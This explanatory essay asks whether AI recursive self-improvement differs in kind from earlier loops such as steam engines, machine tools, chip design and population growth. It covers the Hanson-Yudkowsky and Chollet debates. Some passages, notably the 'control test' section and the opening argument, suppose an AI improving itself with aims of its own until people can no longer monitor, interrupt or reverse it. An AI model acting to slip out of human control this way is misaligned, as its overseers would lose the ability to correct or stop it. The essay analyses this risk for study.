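# Is AI recursive self-improvement different in kind from earlier technological feedback loops?

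## What would it mean for this feedback loop to differ in kind?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems in making more capable AI systems. Researchers have done this in small ways for about a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes how they have used AI to find better ways of training neural networks, design a faster method of multiplying matrices, write code for new models and run experiments on them. The term dates back at least to 2001, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used it, but it became widely known only in 2026. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI*, it spread across social media that year after the AI company Anthropic reported how much its models had sped up its engineers.

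Older technologies also helped make their successors. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design each generation of computer chips on computers that use the previous generation. People disagree about whether AI is another example of this or different in kind.

Those who see a break argue that every earlier loop improved the machine but not its designer. A better engine raised more coal, but a person still had to think of the next engine, at human speed, and could decide not to build it. AI research consists largely of thinking, so an AI system good enough at it would take over the part of the loop that used to hold back the rest. It might do this work far faster than any person, in as many copies as there are chips to run them, and with aims of its own. In their view, nobody would then be able to moderate the process.

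The reply is that technological feedback loops have always compounded, and that the designer's brainpower was seldom their only limit. Experiments take time, chip factories take years to build, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. People also still choose what AI companies build. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a version of this view in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. He expects AI models to become central to AI development, with socially destabilising results. But he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because adding agents and computing power also adds friction and repetition.

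### Gain per round, generation time and elasticity

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. For example, a workshop might build each new set of machine tools with its best existing set. If the first set has a quality of 100 and each set is 10% better than the one that made it, quality rises to 110, 121 and 133 in the first three rounds and reaches 259 after ten. The loop is reinforcing because each round starts with better tools and so adds more than the last, from 10 points in the first round to almost 24 in the tenth.

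The 10% gain per round may not stay constant. If it halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the tools keep improving forever but never get much past 121. If it rises instead, from 10% to 20% to 30%, growth is faster than exponential, since exponential growth means the same percentage gain in every period. All three workshops contain a reinforcing loop, so we can't infer much about the pattern of growth from the presence of one.

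The generation time is how long one full round of the loop takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. The workshop that improves by a steady 10% each round doubles its quality in a little over seven years if a round takes a year, and in a little over seven months if a round takes a month. For AI, Ord estimates that a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, a better method for the main training phase of a model takes months, and an improvement to the software wrapped around a finished model can take seconds.

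Many mathematical models of RSI leave out generation time, the time each round of improvement takes. They treat progress as continuous, and in the usual models any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at some finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on leaving out the rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, the total is finite however large the gains. Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years if the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, but they don't fit into any finite period if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If a loop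 reached its minimum generation time and still gained the same percentage each round, it would grow exponentially at a much higher rate than before, until it reached some other limit.

Economists measure the strength of a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. The most important elasticity here links a technology's level to the rate at which new improvements arrive. If the level doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, improvements arrive about 1.4 times as fast, which is too slow to keep up with the doubled level, so the percentage growth rate falls by nearly a third. With an elasticity of 1, improvements arrive twice as fast and the growth rate stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they arrive about 2.8 times as fast and the growth rate rises. When a loop has several links, their elasticities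 multiply. For example, if 1% better algorithms make a model 0.5% more capable, and a 1% more capable model speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.8%, the elasticity of the whole loop is 0.4.

### Why people talk past one another about RSI

In a research note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, classified the ways people use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Everybody agrees that it refers to feedback in which models' abilities help to improve models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. RSI began years ago under the loosest definition, but under the strictest, as Favaro and Clark wrote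 in June 2026, "we are not there yet". People who agree on all the facts about AI research can therefore still disagree about whether RSI has started.

Even a single author may use the term in more than one sense. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects quotations from 1965 onwards, including one from Clark's newsletter, also of June 2026. In it, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speed-up compounds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the technical terms "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" also fail to distinguish between very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to a system that conducts AI research.

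Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term for technical purposes and define four others:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably qualify, and AI has for a long time.
- AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. Companies might go on employing people all the same, because of regulation or slow adoption.
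- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute (the computing power that goes into training models) or other outside inputs.
- An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, is growth of AI capabilities to infinity in finite time. Most other authors mean only very rapid growth driven by AI improving AI.

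People most often confuse the middle two, but neither implies the other. A fully automated laboratory could make fewer discoveries each year, while a laboratory with a fixed human staff could speed up each year because its AI tools kept improving, even with people still working on every project. Ord's inclusive sense of RSI is the most practical for everyday use. It covers any case where AI contributes to better AI, however much of the work people still do, and leaves "fully autonomous RSI" as the name for the case where people do none.

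### Good's argument

Most claims of a break rely on reasoning from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, so Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument is about fully autonomous RSI, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

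The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed the argument step by step. People build AI₁, the first system more intelligent than its makers. AI₁ creates AI₂, which surpasses it by at least the margin by which AI₁ surpassed people. AI₂ creates AI₃ in the same way, and enough such steps lead to a system far more intelligent than any human. The doubtful assumption is that the margin never shrinks. If people could build AI₁, and AI₁ is a better designer than they are, it can plausibly build something better than itself, but the improvement may be smaller. To get a margin that does not shrink, one has to assume what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

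Chalmers describes how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might yield only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, as in the workshop that stalls near 121. There might be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be much better designers. Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably" on similar grounds, since ideas may become harder to find and some scarce input may block the loop. The philosopher David Thorstad finds the support for the thesis thin, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique. He notes that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, while the intelligence of computers rose by much less. This is a fair reason not to assume proportionate returns anywhere, but it concerns the effect of extra hardware, so it is weaker evidence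 about what a more intelligent designer could do with the same hardware.

Chalmers has a partial defence. The thesis only has to hold long enough to produce large gains, and a hundred successive 10% increases would multiply the starting level almost 14,000 times. His argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, but other abilities would then rise only to the extent that they correlate with it.

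Both sides tend to understate how hard it is to measure gains in "intelligence". Whether the gains are proportionate can depend on the scale used. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Good gave a reason to expect one improvement to lead to another, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large. Only evidence about actual AI research can provide that.

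### Three tests of a difference in kind

Calling a feedback loop "different in kind" could mean at least three things, and one can check each for steam engines as well as AI.

The acceleration test is whether progress keeps speeding up while human labour and other outside inputs stay fixed. These inputs must stay fixed because an industry that keeps hiring researchers may speed up without any help from its own products. A loop passes when its total elasticity exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues report that this elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so a clear pass would set AI apart. Their rough calculation for AI in 2026 also falls below one. Elasticities change, so a loop may accelerate for a while and then stall when progress is limited by the parts of the work that AI does not improve.

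The pace test is whether a human step still sets the generation time. Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks, two of which go to people reading results and choosing what to try next. AI that did everything else instantly would cut the round to two weeks and no further. Cunningham quotes three milestones from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that offer a way to grade the change. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a sector going with no people in it. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress, so human review only adds delay. A loop can still be slow when people no longer set its pace, for example if each round has to wait months for a training run to finish.

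The control test is whether people still decide what counts as an improvement, and can stop the loop or reverse what it has done. A team that writes none of the code is still in control if it sets the goals, understands the results and can withdraw a bad model, but not if it approves changes it cannot follow. Good claimed that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many who quote him leave out this condition, though a Gizmodo article includes it. Control is the hardest of the tests to quantify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them, but notes that neither has an agreed measure.

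The answers can differ for the same feedback loop. No human step sets the pace of the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, since each generation of fissions takes a fraction of a second, yet operators set the power level and can shut the reactor down. Fully autonomous RSI would involve no people in any round, but it would still peter out if its gains kept shrinking. A loop could also accelerate without additional staff while people approved each new model and kept the old ones ready in case they had to revert.

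A feedback loop can fail the acceleration test and still be dangerous. Ord ends with a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. If A(t) is the path that AI capability would have taken with human researchers alone, the new path is A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, so exponential growth stays exponential rather than reaching infinity in a finite time. But society gets a decade of progress every year. A law that takes two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of change, and safety research that still moved at its old speed would fall another nine years behind every year. A difference of degree in speed could therefore decide the control test, because people might keep every formal power to stop the loop but realize too late that they should have used it.

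## How did earlier technologies feed their own progress, and what limited them?

### Steam engines, coal and iron

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. It turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, so few people wanted one far from a mine. The inefficiency hardly mattered at the mine, because the owners could burn small coal that nobody would buy. With the water gone, miners could dig deeper, and some of the extra coal fueled more engines. Historians estimate that British coal output rose from about 3 million tons in 1700 to 15 million in 1800, though canals and growing cities also contributed.

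Iron and steam engines formed a second feedback loop. Ironmasters learned to smelt with coke, a fuel made from coal, and in the 1720s they began casting engine cylinders in iron, which was cheaper than brass. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton started up their first two commercial engines in 1776. One drained a coal mine, and the other blew air into the blast furnace of John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who supplied cylinders for their engines.

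Engineers rated steam engines by how much water they could lift with a bushel of coal. On this measure, the best engines improved about twentyfold between 1712 and the 1830s, doubling roughly every 28 years. People designed every improvement. Watt had his main idea in 1765, after repairing a model of Newcomen's engine for the University of Glasgow. The engine wasted most of its steam by heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Cheap coal and iron made engines worth improving, but didn't help Watt work out how to improve them.

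Watt needed another eleven years to turn the idea into a commercial engine, partly because he ran short of money and partly because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. Later improvements came faster where engineers shared their results. Coal was expensive in Cornwall, and from 1811 the engineers of its tin and copper mines published monthly figures for each engine, so everyone could see which designs worked. Average performance more than tripled by the mid-1840s. Physics set the final limit. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures between which a heat engine works limit its efficiency, whatever its design.

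### Machine tools that make better machine tools

Watt's accurate cylinder came from a different feedback loop, between machine tools and steam engines. In 1774 Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and he soon used the same approach for engine cylinders. Boulton reported that one cylinder 50 inches across was off by no more than the thickness of an old shilling. Better machine tools made better engines possible, and workshops later used engines to drive their machine tools.

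A tool that only copies can't improve on itself. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a long screw, called the lead screw, moved the cutter along a turning metal rod to cut a new screw. The new thread had the same spacing as the lead screw, errors included. Making a better screw required a way to cancel those errors. One method used a long nut that gripped many threads at once, so that threads slightly too far apart offset others slightly too close together. Once the better screw became a lathe's lead screw, every screw cut on that lathe was better too.

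Flat surfaces posed the same problem. A workman can make a flat metal plate without already having one by scraping three plates until each fits the other two. Two plates aren't enough, because they can fit each other when one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. If all three fit each other, they must be flat, because a domed plate would need two hollow partners, and those wouldn't fit each other.

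Maudslay's measuring instrument could read to about a ten-thousandth of an inch. By the 1850s Joseph Whitworth, who had once worked for him, had a machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch. This was a hundredfold gain in about fifty years, although ordinary workshops lagged far behind. A firm could build a new lathe in months, but new ways of removing errors came much more rarely, and they spread mostly as Maudslay's former employees opened their own workshops.

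The supply of skilled people limited this loop, and so did heat. A one-inch steel bar lengthens by about 12 millionths of an inch when it warms by one degree Celsius, so at Whitworth's level of precision, the warmth of a hand could spoil a measurement. Most customers also did not find such accuracy worth the price.

### Computers that help to design the next chips

Unlike engines or lathes, computers do some of the design work for their successors. The inventor Douglas Engelbart made this a deliberate strategy in the 1960s, but chip designers came to it out of necessity. Intel's first commercial microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Engineers drew its circuits by hand, and technicians cut the patterns out of sheets of red film.

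Designing chips by hand stopped being practical as they grew. In 1973 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released SPICE, a program that calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit before anyone manufactures it. In the late 1980s engineers began using programs that turn a written description of what a chip should do into a network of logic gates. The largest chips now have more than 100 billion transistors, too many for any team to place by hand.

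Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, predicted in 1975 that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and for decades companies planned their factories and products around that schedule. Designing a new processor typically takes a few years. The factory then needs around three months to produce the first chips, because each wafer of silicon goes through hundreds of steps. If tests reveal a serious mistake, the designers have to correct it and wait again. Faster computers shorten the simulations engineers use to design chips, but engineers use much of the added speed to simulate bigger chips.

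People still decide what the chip is for, how to organise it and whether the test results are good enough. Manufacturing has become at least as large an obstacle as these human decisions. Around 2005, shrinking transistors stopped raising clock speeds much, because faster chips would have overheated. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre manufacturing process in 2016 but didn't ship chips made with it in volume until 2019. Better design software could do little about the delay, because the problem was in manufacturing.

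### People and ideas

All three loops depended on people with ideas, and technology also affected how many people there were. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this longer loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), starting from two assumptions.

He took the first from Thomas Malthus. Land is limited, so each extra person adds less food than the last, and population grows until income per person falls to the level at which births equal deaths. A better plough makes everyone richer for a while, but after some generations its main effect is a larger population on the same land.

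The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use every invention because ideas are what economists call "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. A plough takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. The level of technology, A, therefore grows at the rate g × p, where g is inventiveness per person and p is population.

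Since technology determines how many people the land can support, the population's percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size. If the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so it adds four times as many people each year. This is much faster than exponential growth, and if nothing interrupted it, the population would become infinite in a finite time.

Kremer tested this against estimates of world population going back a million years. Some appear below, each with the average growth rate from that date to the next in his full series.

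| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year. The fit is rough. Population fell during the century of the Black Death and stagnated between 1600 and 1650, when war devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty collapsed. The early figures are little better than educated guesses, although Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the relationship rather than create it.

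His other test used a natural experiment that began at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus restored contact. As predicted, the Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

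Kremer calculates that chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in order of size only once in 24 times. This is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. When he fitted the model to the Old World, it also predicted only about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

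The loop weakened once people became richer. People can have only so many children, so at some point technology improves faster than the population can grow, and income per person rises. The simple model ignores this limit and assumes that population catches up with technology immediately. When incomes are low, extra income means that more children survive, but at higher incomes people have fewer children, perhaps because their time is worth more and education costs more. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, but not because of famine.

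In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the historical trend in population growth and, presumably as a joke, concluded that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, it is about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. Their curve fit the data well for most of history. It failed because better technology stopped leading to more people, which had been one link in the feedback loop.

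### A few large jumps in the pace of growth

In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises smoothly with population. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead modelled two million years of world output as a few long periods, or "modes", each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years. The farming economy, which became dominant around 4900 BC, doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

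Hanson suggests that a new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside a slow-growing economy, and that the whole economy speeds up only once this sector is a large part of it. He offers science as a possible example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. New modes may also need an economy of some minimum size or density before they can start, which would explain why nobody adopted them earlier.

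Hanson's figures are too fragile to support a forecast that another jump of the same size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he reached a doubling time of 6.3 years only by assuming that the transition to industry was still unfinished. At the 15-year rate, the industrial economy grew about 60 times as fast as the farming economy, rather than 144 times.

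Growth hasn't moved towards Hanson's figure since. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the time world output took to double fell from 1,000 years in the Middle Ages to 15 years by 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took even longer. Hanson's method for dating the next jump gave 1976 or 1996, and both years have passed.

The data are another weakness. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so economists infer it largely from population estimates. Hanson, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the evidence on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". In the online discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a participant who built another long-run growth model doubts that elaborate mathematics adds much insight when the data are this bad.

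The broad pattern holds despite these objections. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so another large acceleration would have precedents. But those transitions were slow by human standards, since farming took thousands of years to spread and even the industrial revolution took several generations to change growth across the world.

### Two brakes on new ideas

Kremer's simple model assumes that each inventor adds the same percentage to technology whatever people have already discovered. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation without that assumption, and economists now use it to study recursive self-improvement. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

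Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ (read "A-dot") is how much it improves per year. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The other two symbols are the brakes:

- **λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort.** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
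- **β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.** If β is zero, a fixed team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If it is above zero, the percentage shrinks as technology advances, because people have already made the easier discoveries.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. As A rises, the number of researchers must also rise, or growth slows. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology eventually grows by 4% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

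Kremer estimated a similar equation by combining the long history of population with modern growth rates. Assuming that technology now improves by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, he got an exponent of 1.2 on population and 0.4 on existing technology. An exponent above 1 on population suggests that larger populations made each person more inventive, perhaps because people could specialise. The exponent of 0.4 on technology means that if population had stayed fixed, each doubling of technology would have cut technology's percentage growth rate by about a third.

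Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated by itself, without any effect from population. To match the historical record, the yearly increase in technology would have to be proportional to about the fourth power of its existing level. The doubling of technology after the Second World War should then have made its growth rate eight times as high, but no increase close to that occurred.

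### The growing cost of Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the best direct evidence for the second brake in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the percentage growth each researcher produces. To estimate the number of researchers, they divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't look like more research. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising while research productivity fell. Their best-known example is Moore's law. To keep the density of chips doubling at its usual rate, companies need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

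Jones's equation shows how much the extra researchers mattered. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, density doubled about 21 times, or about two million-fold. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, so that λ is 1, the 18-fold rise in their number implies that β was about 0.2. The elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing technology would then be about 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1 but closer to it than Cunningham and colleagues suggest. If the industry had kept its original number of researchers, density would have risen only about 900-fold, and by the end each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

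Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and his co-authors treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. The objection is that the latest doubling of chip density naturally takes more people, because it adds millions of times as much density as the first one did. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "harder", since a researcher today adds more than a hundred thousand times as much density as one in the early 1970s. But the acceleration test is about percentage growth, and the industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep that rate steady.

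The decline may not be permanent. An essay from the funder Open Philanthropy points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Jones's equation assumes constant exponents, so it can't rule out a discovery that makes many later ones easier.

### Acceleration, pace and control before AI

The earlier loops compounded for long periods, but mainly while the number of people involved grew. World growth accelerated for thousands of years because population was part of the loop, and chip density kept doubling because companies kept hiring. On the estimates above, both fail the acceleration test when human labour is held fixed. There are probably too few records of how many people worked on steam engines and machine tools to do the same calculation, but in both cases the new ideas came from people, not the machines. For AI, it is an open question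 whether software could take the place of L in Jones's equation.

A human step limited the pace of almost every round. Watt couldn't complete his engine until he had an idea, money and someone who could bore a cylinder. In Kremer's loop, a new inventor takes about twenty years to grow up. Chip design is the partial exception, because computers already do most of the detailed work and the factory often sets the pace. Even if the human steps took no time, each wafer would still spend months in production.

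People also kept control of each step, since somebody had to decide to build each engine or lathe. They had much less control over the loop as a whole. A mine owner could refuse to buy an engine, but his competitors could then undercut him, and no single person could have halted the growth of coal mining. Governments responded slowly. In 1842, 130 years after Newcomen built his engine, Parliament banned women and girls of any age, and boys under ten, from working underground in British mines. Even such a late response could change how the industry worked, because each round of the loop took years or decades. Nuclear chain reactions and electronic trading leave people far less time to respond.

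## Is AI only the latest tool used to improve tools?

On one view, an AI model that helps write its successor's code is just another tool for making better tools, and we should expect it to speed up progress about as much as earlier ones did. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart deliberately tried to use each improved tool to build better ones, and his attempt later became the main test case in a debate about AI.

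### Engelbart's plan

In 1962, most programmers punched their programs into cards, handed them to an operator and waited for a printout. Engelbart, then at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted people to work at a screen connected to a computer that could store, search and rearrange their notes, plans and programs. The Doug Engelbart Institute sums up his aim as "getting smarter at getting smarter", and he expected people's skills and working methods to develop together with the equipment.

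Engelbart proposed starting with computer programmers. A program has an exact grammar, so a computer can work on it more easily than on ordinary prose, and anyone can check whether the finished program runs. His own project also needed programmers, so its members could use whatever they invented. Four to six people would build tools for the programming their research required, then use those tools to build the next ones. He thought careful measurement could wait because large gains would be obvious, and he recommended more formal experiments only if none had appeared after about a year. Later, one team would go on improving the researchers' tools while another adapted the results for everyone else.

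Engelbart began receiving funding for a laboratory in 1963. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, everyone on his team, from programmers to project managers, worked in the new way. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used, to about a thousand computer professionals.

### Hanson's imaginary company

In November 2008 Robin Hanson used Engelbart's project to challenge the idea that an AI might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky defended the idea in a long exchange of blog posts with Hanson, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects. "Foom" is their word for such a takeoff.

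Hanson starts with tools that help improve one another, as machine tools and steam engines did. A group of such tools can improve quickly for a while if each round of improvement is short and the tools help one another a lot. He thinks these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then imagines an investor reading the business plan of a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. UberTool may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asks what could convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

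Hanson thought Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else that he knew of. Engelbart saw very early that computer tools would be good at improving one another, foresaw many of them in detail, and led a skilled team that built them. But as Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* (2008), Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

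Hanson doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. A good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually accumulate as a large community builds and uses it. Someone who had seen a modern word processor would still have to work out which mistakes people make most often, what they want to undo, and what should happen when two people edit the same page. Hanson asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

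Engelbart's project is only a rough test of this. He never claimed that his team could take over the world, and he showed his inventions to the public instead of hoarding them. The money ran out, so nobody knows what another twenty years would have produced. Hanson also asks whether one group could leave everyone else behind, and a technology can transform the economy without that happening. Coal, iron and steam transformed Britain's economy although no single firm pulled far ahead of the rest. Still, Engelbart's team used its own tools for years. If those tools had greatly increased its ability to make new ones, some sign should have appeared before the funding ended.

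### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in a post titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He agreed that the tools were useful, but argued that they did little for the part of the work that produces new tools. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and the computer didn't help with that. Similarly, a faster way to type up ideas for software won't give a programmer many more of them if her best ones come to her away from the computer.

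He compares this to an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If engineers run the compiler on its own code, it might become 50% faster. But the faster compiler still makes the same changes to any program it receives, so running it on itself again brings no further gain.

To describe the general case, Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics and uses it for the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter and so on, for a total of two, counting the first. If k is 0.9, the total is ten, and if k is 1 or more, the process continues until something else stops it. Yudkowsky thinks k was well below 1 for Engelbart. In one of his examples, a 50% gain in productivity leads to a further 10% and then 1%, so the team ends up about two-thirds more productive and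 stays there. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, working 50% faster raises its overall rate of progress by 0.5%.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary mouse that raises its user's IQ by one point with every click. Its user would soon be better at designing mice, and at everything else. He explains the difference by dividing what goes into an invention into levels. An engineer uses knowledge about steel to design a bridge, scientific method to acquire such knowledge, and a brain to do both. Changes at the deeper levels affect everything above them. Engelbart could improve people's knowledge and methods, but no software could turn an ordinary user into another Engelbart. An AI that improved its own thinking algorithms would be making changes at the level of the brain.

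Engelbart saw it as an advantage that his plan could begin before anyone understood human thought or made computers more intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks the same feature kept the feedback loop weak.

When Yudkowsky suggested that a computer gives people a 10% advantage at various problems, Hanson asked whether he really believed that modern tools had made office workers only 10% more productive, even at creating better computer tools. Hanson also asked why only changes to a mind's basic design should count as recursive. He argued that many earlier innovations had brought something new under deliberate control and so made it easier to improve everything else, yet the growth rate rarely changed. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is "reinvestable improvement", the part that goes into making still better tools, rather than general office productivity.

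That is the right quantity to ask about, but Yudkowsky had no measurement of it, and his percentages are only illustrations. Chip design suggests that the reinvested part can be large, since nobody could lay out a modern chip without computers, but the industry still had to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace. This fits Yudkowsky's view that better tools can't sustain acceleration while human brains do the inventing, but it fits Hanson's equally well, since he would expect progress to depend on a growing community whether or not the brains in it changed.

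### What would refute each side

If Yudkowsky is right, tools will bring limited gains for as long as people do the inventing. Once AI does the inventing, and each new system is better at it than the last, each gain should help produce the next. An older industry or economy that kept accelerating with a fixed number of researchers would count against the first claim, but neither the chip industry nor the world economy is an example.

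The second half would fail if AI systems took over nearly all AI research and kept getting better at it, but progress still slowed whenever companies stopped adding chips and people. Hanson's argument would be weakened if a small group with a fixed supply of computers kept accelerating without outside help.

Most of what anyone could observe before then fits both arguments. If AI did half the research and progress sped up somewhat, Hanson could call the AI a good tool, and Yudkowsky could reply that people were still doing the half that mattered. Yudkowsky could also say that any disappointing system was not yet a good enough inventor. The prediction is therefore useful only if its defenders say in advance which parts of research AI must take over before they expect acceleration.

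### Chollet on science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, applied the argument for continuity to civilization as a whole in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

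Chollet thinks self-improving systems are everywhere. Better manufacturing robots can make better robots, an empire can use its conquests to conquer more, and an investor with more money can earn more. He considers science perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He argues that most of our ability to solve problems lies in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, so civilization has been improving its own intelligence for a long time. He thinks better brains would contribute to this process without changing its character.

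Chollet gives two reasons why such systems don't explode. The first is bottlenecks. In the podcast clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but says that once they improve one part of a system, another part limits it. The second is that growth creates extra work. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer training, specialise more narrowly and find it harder to coordinate. He concludes that scientific progress is roughly linear, and points out that physics arguably advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

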